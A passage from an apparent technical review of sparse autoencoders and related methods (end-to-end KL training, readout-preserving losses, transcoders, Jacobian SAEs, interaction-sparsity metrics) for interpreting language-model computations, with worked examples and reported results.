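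Some fragmentation will remain at any L0 and width, because a concept that occupies several dimensions needs several directions, and an ordinary SAE has no way to keep them together. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups the directions. On artificial data, its method captured each 16-dimensional feature with an average of 1.2 groups, each containing 16 directions.

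In image models, the trouble can come from counting sparsity separately for each patch of the image. Shuffling the patches doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't reward using one feature for a whole staircase. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) added a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share features. This improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings, but fine detail was reconstructed somewhat less well.

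Even with good settings, we may not know whether the model reads "red square" or "red". The experiment on "short" suggests a test. One can ablate "red square" twice, once whole and once with the "red" direction removed from it, and measure an effect that all red things share, such as a higher probability of the word "red". If only the first ablation changes this effect, the later layers were reading "red", and the "red square" feature mattered only because it contained the "red" direction.

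## Choosing what the training loss preserves

Even with a good L0 and width, a sparse dictionary does not reconstruct activations exactly, and the training loss determines where the errors fall. The usual loss, squared error, measures the distance between the reconstruction and the original activation. Two alternatives measure the error's effects. One compares the unchanged model's output with and without the reconstruction, so it trains directly for frozen-model reading. The other compares linear predictors fitted to the original activations with predictors fitted to the reconstructions, so it trains for refitted readouts. None of the three losses trains for concentration.

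### Squared error and what later layers need

Squared error penalizes an SAE for omitting a direction along which activations vary a lot, even if no later layer responds to that direction. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Just before layer 10, activations vary most along a direction that mainly separates the first token of a text from the rest. At later positions, replacing the activation's component along this direction with the component from a different text changed the output less than doing the same for any of the 29 next most variable directions. A standard SAE, trained with squared error, still reproduced this component accurately, while an SAE trained partly on the model's output reproduced it well only for the first token. The standard SAE also had a cluster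 of 593 features that pointed away from this direction, compared with two such features in the other SAE.

The opposite problem is a feature with small values but a strong effect on the output. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson et al., 2024) addresses this with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. Its encoder keeps a fixed number of features per token, as TopK does, but uses the gradients to choose them. At the same sparsity, its reconstructions preserved the model's performance better.

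Within one dictionary design, squared error is still a fair guide to how much a reconstruction changes the model's output. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that squared error and the change in output follow a clean power law as a dictionary grows at a fixed L0. Squared error is a less reliable guide between designs, since switching to TopK improved the output more than it improved squared error. Even a good reconstruction can make the model much worse at predicting text. When a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing budget.

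SAE errors seem to do about as much damage to a model's output as typical variation of the same size in real activations. Researchers had suspected that the errors were unusually harmful because Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the output much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with random directions that follow the pattern of variation in real activations. Moving activations in these directions usually changed the output about as much as the SAE's errors did, although the match varied between layers.

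### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues introduced *end-to-end* SAEs, which turn frozen-model reading into the training loss. The loss compares the next-token probabilities that the model gives with and without the reconstruction. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for original probabilities $p$ and new probabilities $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

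The KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the original model gives "pet" and "toy" a probability of 0.5 each, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is about 0.14. The original end-to-end loss adds only an L1 penalty on the code to this divergence. It has no term for reconstructing the activation at the SAE's own layer, although later papers often describe it as a mixture of KL and squared error.

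Even with frozen weights, a reconstruction can produce the same output through different later neurons. Suppose one later neuron responds to cats and another to dogs, both raise the probability of "pet" by the same amount, and nothing else reads the two directions. A dictionary could then reconstruct every cat as a dog. The output would stay the same, so the KL divergence would be zero, and the dictionary would need one feature instead of two. But anyone who traced the computation would wrongly conclude that the dog neuron handles texts about cats.

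To make such detours less likely, Braun and colleagues tested a variant that also matches later activations. If the SAE sits at layer $l$ of $L$, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the SAE, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL} + \phi \lVert f \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\phi$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the last two terms. In the example, the cat and dog directions remain in the residual stream, so the next layer's activations would differ and the last term would penalise the swap. The loss still leaves out the SAE's own layer, which allows the dictionary to drop variation that has no effect further on.

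All three kinds of dictionary were trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layer 6, and each started with 46,080 features. The "loss increase" is how much worse the model predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

| Training loss | L0 | Features in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Squared error | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
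| Output only | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At an L0 of about 40, training on the output cut the loss increase by more than half. For the same loss increase, the standard SAE needed 69 active features per token and the output-only SAE needed 27.5. Making the standard SAE wider or doubling its training data did not noticeably narrow the gap. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

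The output-only SAE also changed how the model reached its predictions. Its errors were much larger than the standard SAE's at every later layer, although the two SAEs affected the predictions equally. With the extra term, the errors in the last layers were almost the same as the standard SAE's. When Braun and colleagues changed the random seed, output-only training produced quite different features, while the other two losses produced similar ones. Many different dictionaries can evidently produce the same output, and they can't all contain the model's own features. This is a good reason to prefer the variant with the extra term, even though it needed a few more active features.

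Part of the mismatch comes from scale. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, so a reconstruction that points in the right direction but is too short gives the next layer the same input as one of the correct length. Shorter reconstructions have smaller code entries and a lower L1 penalty, so output-only training favours them. At layer 6, for tokens after the first, the output-only reconstructions had on average 31% of the original length, compared with 56% for the variant and 92% for the standard SAE. Later layers add vectors of the usual size to the shortened output-only stream, so their contributions count for about three times as much as they should. Correcting the length removed much of the error at later layers but did not change the order of the three SAEs.

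Both end-to-end dictionaries showed less feature splitting than the standard SAE. The standard SAE had separate features for the word "by" in phrases like "led by", "stop by" and "posted by", while the variant's features in the same region responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. In automated tests, Braun and colleagues found the variant's features at least as easy to describe as the standard SAE's.

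Lee and Heimersheim tested individual features from the same GPT-2 SAEs. They added the write directions of inactive features to activations, at lengths up to slightly more than the typical distance between two activations, and measured the KL divergence between the original and changed outputs. With L0 at about 30, the output-only features had the weakest effects, although Lee and Heimersheim had expected the end-to-end features to have the strongest. Standard features had stronger effects than the variant's features at short lengths, but the difference shrank at longer lengths.

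This result is evidence against the idea that end-to-end training finds the directions to which the model is most sensitive. It is less clearly evidence against the features themselves, because adding a feature where it does not belong can have a large effect even if the model does not use that feature as a variable. Lee and Heimersheim also caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may not be fair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

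### A short fine-tune gives most of the benefit

End-to-end training is slow because every batch has to pass through the language model both with and without the SAE, and the gradients have to pass back through the later layers. It also rules out two common savings, stopping the model's run at the SAE's layer and reusing stored activations for several dictionaries. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short final stage is usually enough. An SAE trains with squared error for 475 million tokens and then, for the last 25 million, with

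$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big).$$

Squared error can be 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer. Training resets $\alpha$ on each batch to the ratio of the two, so they contribute equally to the loss.

The fine-tune removed 20 to 50% of the loss increase. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 40, 80 or 160 active features per token, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time. With 20 active features it did worse, and training had not fully converged. Fine-tuning on KL alone gave almost the same prediction loss but much worse reconstructions, so keeping squared error in the mixture helps keep reconstructions close to the original activations with little effect on prediction loss.

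The features probably don't change much in such a short stage. Karvonen got more than half of the benefit by adding only a rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights. In the decoder, such a correction can shift the write directions only within one plane, which is far too restricted to give thousands of features new meanings. A small linear layer or MLP after the SAE gave about 60% of the benefit, and adding either one after the fine-tune gave little further improvement. These methods all seem to correct the same simple error, which is common to SAEs trained with squared error.

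In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that the output can improve while the code stays the same. For each token, their SAE reconstructs the layer state that matters most for predicting the next token. They froze its encoder and fine-tuned only the decoder to match the output of Llama 3.2 1B. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98 on the paper's scale. Any given activation still had exactly the same features active, so labeling features by the texts that activate them would not have revealed the change.

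The same experiment shows how matching a model differs from predicting text well. Before the fine-tune, the reconstructions improved Llama's predictions, lowering its loss by 0.20 compared with its own activations. After the fine-tune, the loss was 0.07 above the original. In the earlier example, if the next word is "pet", raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the prediction loss from 0.69 to 0.29, but raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.14. Because a reconstruction that improves the model's predictions has changed what the model does, KL divergence is the better measure of whether later layers read a reconstruction as they read the original.

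A low KL is still weak evidence about the quality of the learned features. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reasonably uses KL to check that sparse codes keep the information the model uses. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries whose write directions are kept close to their random starting points achieve nearly as low a KL as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes a lower one.

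*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts the model to the SAE by training small changes to the model's weights, which also brings the output closer to the original. In Karvonen's comparison, fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than adapting the whole model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. Adapting the later layers also suits our question poorly, because it changes the layers whose reading of the features we want to understand.

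The KL fine-tune had mixed effects on tests of individual features. With ReLU SAEs on Gemma, scores rose on RAVEL, which measures whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without affecting the others, but fell on a test of removing misleading cues from a classifier. With TopK SAEs, the changes were small and roughly in the opposite directions. SAEs trained fully end-to-end did clearly worse on both tests and on absorption, despite similar prediction loss.

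Karvonen suggests that end-to-end SAEs might be closer to what the model computes but harder to interpret with current benchmarks. That could explain a poor absorption score, but it is a weaker explanation for a poor RAVEL score, because RAVEL measures effects on the model's answers. The poor scores may also arise because end-to-end training processes whole texts in order, while standard training shuffles activations from many texts, but larger batches made little difference in a fine-tuning experiment.

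### Preserving what a new linear readout can recover

Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAE trains for refitted readouts instead. ("Decoder" here means a linear predictor, not the half of the SAE that writes the reconstruction.) Let $X$ be a matrix with one activation in each of its $n$ rows, and let $y$ list a target value for each row, such as 1 for tokens about cats and 0 for others. Ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ that minimise $\frac{1}{n}\lVert Xw - y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. Its predictions are $K_X y$, where

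$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1} X^\top .$$

The matrix $K_X$, the *ridge operator*, converts any list of targets into the predictions of the best penalised linear readout. A reconstruction $\hat X$ has its own operator, from a readout fitted afresh. For one target, the distortion is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions:

$$d(y) = \lVert K_X y - K_{\hat X}\, y\rVert_2^2 .$$

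Summing this over a full set of perpendicular targets of length 1 gives $D^2 = \lVert K_X - K_{\hat X}\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $K_X - K_{\hat X}$.

Two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different readouts. For example, suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $X$ is the identity matrix, and let $\lambda = 0.5$. Then $n\lambda = 1$ and $K_X = I(I + I)^{-1}I$, which is 0.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Suppose one reconstruction changes the first activation to (1.5, 0) and leaves the second unchanged. The first diagonal entry of its operator is $1.5^2/(1.5^2+1) = 2.25/3.25 \approx 0.692$, and the second is still 0.5. The distortion is $(0.692 - 0.5)^2 \approx 0.037$ for the target (1, 0), which marks the first token, and zero for the target (0, 1). If the other reconstruction instead changes only the second activation,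 to (0, 1.5), the distortion is zero for (1, 0) and about 0.037 for (0, 1). Both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.25 and one active feature per token.

To compare all three kinds of loss, we add one frozen neuron that applies a ReLU to the first coordinate. The last column shows the squared change in this neuron's output, summed over the two tokens, as a stand-in for the change in the model's output.

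| Reconstruction | Squared error | Total readout distortion $D^2$ | Change in the frozen neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate rebuilt as 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.037 | 0.25 |
| Second coordinate rebuilt as 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.037 | 0 |
| First coordinate rebuilt as 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Second coordinate omitted | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Every activation rotated a quarter turn | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Each loss ranks the reconstructions differently. Squared error is the same for the first three, whereas the readout loss penalises shrinking a coordinate more than stretching it by the same amount. Both losses are equal for the first two reconstructions because the total distortion gives the two targets equal weight. The frozen-neuron loss differs between those two, but it would allow the dictionary to omit the second coordinate altogether.

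Distortion also measures any change in the predictions, including improvements. In the first row, the prediction for the first token rises from 0.5 to 0.692, closer to its target of 1, and this improvement adds to the distortion. Lower distortion therefore means that predictions are closer to those from the original activations, but not necessarily more accurate.

Deshpande keeps squared error in the training loss because readout distortion alone does not penalize rotating the activations. The distortion is zero exactly when $XX^\top = \hat X \hat X^\top$, meaning that all dot products between activations are unchanged. This holds for any rotation or reflection, including the quarter turn that turned off the cat neuron. The full loss is a weighted sum of relative squared error and relative readout distortion, with the usual limit on active features. Low squared error also limits the distortion.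 At a fixed ridge penalty and with activations of bounded size, a reconstruction close enough to the original preserves every readout, but sparse reconstructions don't get that close, so the choice of loss still matters.

### Why the readout cost levels off

Which directions would the readout loss give up? Deshpande answers this for a simplified case where the reconstruction can keep any $r$ directions and does not need a sparse code. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the total squared size of the activations along their $i$-th main direction. Omitting that direction adds $\sigma_i^2$ to the squared error, but adds only

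$$q_i^2 = \left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + n\lambda}\right)^2$$

to the readout distortion. With $n\lambda = 1$, the two costs are:

| Cost in squared error | Cost in readout distortion |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

The readout distortion can't exceed 1. Once a linear readout can easily recover a direction, making it larger hardly improves the recovery, so the last row has ten times the squared error of the third but less than 1.2 times the distortion.

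Dropping a direction with larger $\sigma_i^2$ still increases either loss more, so minimizing either one keeps the $r$ largest directions. This follows because a reconstruction with only $r$ directions has a ridge operator of rank at most $r$, and the best approximation of that rank to $K_X$ keeps its $r$ largest values $q_i$. Keeping the $r$ largest directions of $X$ achieves this. Any difference in which directions a real SAE keeps must therefore come from something the simplified case leaves out, such as the limit on active features or overlap between write directions.

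The order of priority can change if some targets matter more than others. When the important targets line up with the main directions, omitting a direction with weight $\omega_i$ adds $\omega_i q_i^2$ to the loss. In the table, the direction with size 1 would take priority over the one with size 100 if its weight were about four times the other's. Weighting could help someone who knows in advance which variables must remain readable.

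Deshpande tested such weights on artificial data, with weak features in a protected group. Compared with squared error alone, the weighted loss reduced distortion for new combinations of the protected features by a median of 25.3%, and it did better in all ten runs without raising the reconstruction error. The test combinations came from the protected group, so the result does not show whether the loss helps with variables left out of it. The predicted switch from one direction to another did not appear in this sparse setting.

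### Three tests that disagree

For language models, Deshpande used equal weights and random targets, so the method needs no labels. Like squared error, it uses only activations and no information from later layers. It computes the distortion on groups of 128 tokens. The ridge penalty is essential because GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so without it a linear readout could usually fit any 128 target values perfectly, both from the original activations and from almost any reconstruction. The distortion term made each SAE training step about 21% slower, not counting the time to run GPT-2.

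The weight on the new term was the smallest in a preliminary search that cut distortion by at least 10% while keeping reconstruction error within 1% of the standard SAE's. The three GPT-2 pairs mentioned earlier used this weight. Each SAE was trained on activations after block 8 of the model, using 100 million tokens, and had 16,384 features, about 31 of them active per token. The two SAEs in each pair had the same starting weights and data order. The table gives each pair's results relative to training on squared error alone.

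| Pair | Readout distortion | Output KL on web text | Accuracy on the indirect-object task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.6% | −1.0% | −2.39 points |
| 2 | −11.4% | −2.6% | −0.88 points |
| 3 | −10.8% | −2.2% | −1.51 points |

Reconstruction error was also slightly lower in all three pairs, by at most 0.31%. With the new loss, readouts clearly improved for 67 to 69% of random targets and clearly worsened for 9 to 10%. The targets that improved varied almost at random from one pair to the next, so the method does not seem to protect any particular set of variables.

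The output test required only that KL on ordinary text be no more than 1% worse, and all three pairs passed. The indirect-object task gives the model a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which it should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 gets 99.7% of these prompts right with its own activations. In every pair, the new loss also moved the difference between the two names' scores further from the original. An average over web text can easily miss this, because few tokens depend on tracking who gave what to whom.

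In Deshpande's Pythia-160M pair, classifiers limited to five learned features scored only 0.004 lower with the new loss, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores rose in 29 of the 60 concept families and fell in the other 31. Classifiers that could use the whole reconstruction did about equally well with either loss. The new loss therefore lowered distortion on random targets without visibly improving results on named concepts, even with refitted readouts, perhaps because those concepts were already easy to recover.

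The two SAEs in each pair had nearly the same squared error and L0, so neither metric can explain these differences. Better refitted readouts do not necessarily improve frozen-model reading or concentration, because the formula for distortion includes neither the later layers' weights nor the code.

The main result comes from three pairs at one layer of one small model, which is enough to show that the effect repeats there but not how large it is elsewhere. The concentration result depends on a single Pythia pair with a quarter of the training data. It is also unclear whether the method needs to refit readouts. A fixed reweighting of squared error, based on the same levelling-off penalties, might achieve much of the gain, but none of the versions Deshpande tried had a comparable reconstruction error, so the comparison remains open.

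The short fine-tune on KL and squared error is currently the better supported choice for tracing how later layers use a dictionary's features. Comparing later-layer activations before and after the fine-tune is useful because a better output with worse activations suggests that the model is reaching that output through a different computation. It also helps to test a task that depends on a specific mechanism, like the one with the two names, as well as measuring average KL on ordinary text.

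## Training features on the computation between layers

KL fine-tuning makes a dictionary's reconstructions more useful to later layers, but the dictionary still describes activations at only one point in the network. Tracing a computation also requires knowing how features at one layer produce features at the next. Several methods train directly on that step, so the layer that reads the features helps determine which features are learned.

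### Transcoders

When one SAE is trained on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, a connection found between their features on one text may not hold on another. For example, an experiment on one sentence might show that an input feature for Polish surnames activates a particular output feature, but English surnames might activate that output feature too, and some Polish surnames might not. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that an input feature usually acts through many of the layer's neurons, and that how strongly each neuron responds depends on everything else in the input.

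Their solution is to replace the MLP with a *transcoder*. It has the same one-pass encoder and linear decoder as an SAE, but it has to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input $x$. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - (W_d f + b_d)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e).$$

An SAE trained on the MLP's input needs features for anything in that input that varies a lot. A transcoder doesn't need features for variables the MLP ignores, because they would not help predict the MLP's output. However, its squared-error loss counts every part of that output, including parts that no later layer reads. Transcoder training therefore accounts for what the MLP reads, but not for what later layers read.

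The main benefit is a simple connection weight between features in different layers. Let feature $i$ in an earlier transcoder have value $f_i$ and write direction $a_i$, and let feature $j$ in a later transcoder have read direction $b_j$. Feature $i$ adds $f_i a_i$ to the residual stream, so it changes the later feature's reading by

$$f_i\,(a_i \cdot b_j).$$

The dot product depends only on the two transcoders, so it can be computed once for all texts, and only $f_i$ changes with the text. For example, if an earlier feature for "cat" writes along (1, 0) and a later feature reads along (1, −0.75), the connection weight is 1. A "happy" feature that writes along (0.6, 0.8) has a connection weight of 0 to the same later feature. These weights are the entries of the interference matrix $B^\top A$, but with write directions from one layer and read directions from another.

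The same calculation works for the model's token embeddings. One feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small had its largest dot products with the embeddings of tokens such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably detects Polish and similar surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues could suggest this label without looking at any text that activated the feature. To trace a circuit, they find the earlier features that contribute most to a chosen feature, discard the rest, and repeat this for each feature they keep.

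Transcoder features do not seem to be less interpretable than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with a similar number of active features. The comparison may favour transcoders slightly, because the team chose the learning rate using transcoders and used it for both.

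The connection weights do not fully explain the computation between layers. A transcoder never reproduces the MLP exactly, and none of its features account for the error. When a feature at one token affects a feature at another, an attention head carries the effect, and the contribution is a dot product multiplied by the head's attention score. The dot product shows what the head would carry, but the transcoder does not explain why the head attends to that token. A large weight also does not mean that the later feature will activate, because other contributions and the offset may keep its reading below zero.

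A transcoder may also compute the right output in a different way from the MLP. In the earlier example, ten neurons approximated $x^2$ and a later layer read one weighted sum of them. If the MLP's output weights compute that sum, the transcoder has to predict only the sum and doesn't need to represent the by-products. But each transcoder feature is a ReLU, which cannot compute a square, so the transcoder needs several features that become active at different values of $x$. No single one of these features is the variable that later layers read.

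*Cross-layer transcoders*, which Ameisen and colleagues developed in 2025, use more of the network. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate write direction for the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. The prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions of features from all layers up to $\ell$:

$$\hat y^{(\ell)} = \sum_{s \le \ell} W_d^{\,s \to \ell} f^{(s)}.$$

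Training minimises the total error over all the MLPs. If five successive MLPs each strengthen the same variable, five ordinary transcoders need a chain of nearly identical features, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one. The connection weight from that feature to a later one is then the sum of the dot products for every layer in between. The same flexibility means a feature can be wrongly credited with writing something at layer 10 that the model actually computed in steps at layers 7 to 10.

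### The Local Interaction Basis

A more direct way to find out what a layer reads is to measure how sensitive its output is to each part of its input. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of these sensitivities for a given input. Each entry is a slope, showing how much one component of the output changes per unit of change in one component of the input.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) used Jacobians to choose new axes for each layer's activations, working backwards from the final layer. At each layer, they removed directions along which the activations hardly vary and rescaled the rest to have equal variance, so that directions with initially larger variance had no advantage. Then they stacked the Jacobians to the next layer's features across all the data and used a singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly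 they affect the next layer. They dropped directions with almost no effect and scaled the others by the size of their effect.

For instance, if the next layer reads only the sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, every Jacobian row is a multiple of (1, 1), so the method keeps that direction and drops (1, −1).

The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions by variance and ignores later layers. On small networks trained for modular addition, the new basis had mixed results. In the middle layer, about 14 PCA directions across five networks appeared to have no effect on later layers, compared with three directions in the new basis. The new basis had sparser connections through attention in all five networks, but sparser connections through the MLP in only three, and its individual features were not clearly purer.

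The method worked much better on small image classifiers. In all five networks and at every layer, it needed fewer connections than PCA to preserve accuracy, and in one network 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough. It also found one direction per layer that distinguishes animals from vehicles. When Bushnaq and colleagues corrected its value to match the true category, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

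On language models, the method failed to produce a useful description. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the connections before the prediction loss rose by 0.1, but PCA did nearly as well. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others they examined had no clear meaning. They suspect the cause is their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models store features in superposition, no set of perpendicular axes can give each feature its own direction, however well the axes match what the next layer uses.

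### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

A sparse dictionary can have more features than dimensions, so it is natural to combine one with the Jacobian. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one TopK SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output. Besides the two reconstruction errors, the loss includes a penalty on the connections between the codes,

$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|J_{ij}\right|, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial f^{\text{in}}_j},$$

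where $k$ is the number of active features in each code. The aim is for each output feature to depend on only a few input features.

With 32,000 features on each side, the full matrix has about a billion entries for every token, but computing it is feasible because TopK makes nearly all of them zero. If output feature $i$ is not among the $k$ largest, TopK sets it to zero, and a tiny change to the input leaves it there, so row $i$ contains only zeros. An inactive input feature could still have non-zero slopes, because raising it would change what the decoder sends to the MLP. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by applying TopK to the input code a second time before decoding it. The code stays the same, since it already has only $k$ active features, but a tiny increase in an inactive feature now has no effect, so its column contains only zeros too. This leaves $k$ rows and $k$ columns, with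 at most $k^2$ non-zero entries, or 1,024 for $k = 32$.

These entries follow from a short formula. If $a_j$ is the write direction of an active input feature and $b_i$ the read direction of an active output feature, then

$$J_{ij} = b_i \cdot (W_2\, D\, W_1\, a_j),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's input and output weights and $D$ contains the slopes of its neurons. This is the transcoder's connection weight with the real MLP in the middle. The neurons' slopes depend on the input, so unlike a transcoder's weight, $J_{ij}$ can change from one text to another.

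Training a pair of SAEs takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE. Farnik and colleagues report that a moderate penalty ($\lambda$ of about 0.5 for Pythia-410M) makes reconstruction and prediction loss only slightly worse, while leaving far fewer large Jacobian entries than in ordinary SAEs. Above a $\lambda$ of about 1, reconstruction gets clearly worse in the smaller models, almost entirely in the output SAE. Automated interpretability scores stayed about the same.

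A slope describes only small changes, so a connection with a slope near zero could still matter if the input feature changed a lot, but this seems to be rare. When Farnik and colleagues lowered active input features by 1, a large step given a median value of 2.5, the slope correctly predicted the size of the change for 97.7% of pairs. The Jacobian was also much sparser for trained language models than for copies with random weights, and the penalty made a bigger difference in the trained ones. The method therefore picks up something the model has learned, though not necessarily the model's own variables. For example, in one strongly connected pair, both features were active just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't". The output feature seems to repeat the input feature, so the connection is easy to read but reveals little about what the MLP computes.

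### Measuring how sparse the connections are

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, measure *interaction sparsity*, or how few connections between two dictionaries are enough to preserve the model's output. They rank every possible connection by its average influence, estimated with integrated gradients, which add up an output feature's slopes as the input code grows from zero to its actual value. For a fixed series of values of $n$, starting at 1, they keep only the $n$ strongest connections, run the rest of the model, and compute the KL divergence from its original output. The area under the curve of divergence against $n$ is the absolute score, and lower is better. Dividing it by the number of possible connections gives the relative score.

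The same paper introduces *Staircase SAEs*. The dictionary at each layer contains all the features from earlier layers plus a new group. A feature has the same read and write directions at every layer where it appears, but each layer has its own offsets. If a variable stays in the residual stream, the same feature can then represent it from layer to layer. At a typical layer, 55 to 75% of the active features came from earlier groups.

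Most of the experiments used a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The published totals for this model are wrong because they add scores recorded in units of 10,000 to scores recorded in units of 100,000. The last column of the table gives totals calculated after converting the scores to the same unit. A feedforward layer is the MLP alone, while a feedforward block also includes the normalisation before it and the residual connection around it.

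| Compared with TopK SAEs | Score | Published result | With units converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase, feedforward blocks | relative | 59.7% better | 52% better |
| Staircase, feedforward blocks | absolute | 19.2% better | 3% better |
| Staircase, transformer blocks | relative | 63.2% better | 72% better |
| Staircase, transformer blocks | absolute | 29.5% worse | 64% worse |
| Jacobian, feedforward layers | both | 8.5% better | 1% better |

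The Staircase SAEs' advantage comes mainly from dividing the area under the curve by the number of possible connections. A Staircase pair has twice as many possible connections as a TopK pair across a feedforward block, and 20 times as many across the last transformer block. In the toy model, the curves for both stop at 262,144 connections, which is every connection in a TopK pair, so a Staircase pair's extra connections increase the divisor but add nothing to the area. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that adding features that never activate would improve the relative score in the same way. On GPT-2 small, the Staircase SAEs were 38.7% better on the relative score and 22.6% worse on the absolute one. For someone who has to read the circuit, the number of connections that matter is more important than their share of all possible connections, so these results are weak evidence for Staircase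 SAEs. The exception is the toy model's first feedforward block, where even the absolute score was 55% better.

The Jacobian SAEs outperformed TopK in the two middle layers, by 24.5% and 9.6%, but did worse in the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues tested them only across feedforward layers, because the Jacobian becomes too large elsewhere. Attention makes each token depend on all earlier ones, so storing the full Jacobian across one attention layer of GPT-2 small would take about 2.25 terabytes.

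These experiments also measured the trade-off with reconstruction. A second version of the score compares the reduced circuit with the output from the full reconstructions instead of the original model's output, so reconstruction errors have much less influence on how it measures the connections. In the third layer, the strongest Jacobian penalty improved this score by 91%. But the ordinary score became 2.6 times as large, which means the simpler circuit was a much poorer description of the model.

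### Predicting the next layer's code

One can train the features at each layer to predict the features at the next, instead of penalising connections. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin do this in two phases. In the first, a transcoder at each layer uses 64 active features to predict the next layer's activation. They train the final layer's transcoder on the KL divergence between the model's original output and the output from the transcoder's prediction.

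The second phase allows only 32 active features and works backwards. The final transcoder is trained first, again on the model's output, and then frozen. The transcoder before it predicts the next activation as before, but now the frozen encoder turns that prediction into a sparse code. If $\hat z^{(t+1)}$ is this code and $z^{(t+1)}$ is the code for the real activation, the loss is

$$\lVert \hat z^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

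The process then moves back one layer at a time. The tighter limit on active features keeps the transcoders from just repeating what they learned in the first phase. Training from the first layer to the last gave features that were less effective at changing the model's behaviour.

In this phase, the next layer's learned encoder reads a layer's features. The model's own weights affect training only at the end of the chain, through the output loss. Training does not penalize an error that leaves the next encoder's output unchanged, even if the model's neurons would respond to it. Each encoder also takes only one token's activation as input, so it cannot account for what attention will bring in from other tokens, except where that activation already predicts it.

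To trace features across layers, Kaneko and colleagues use the *correspondence matrix*

$$M^{(t)} = W_e^{(t+1)} W_d^{(t)} .$$

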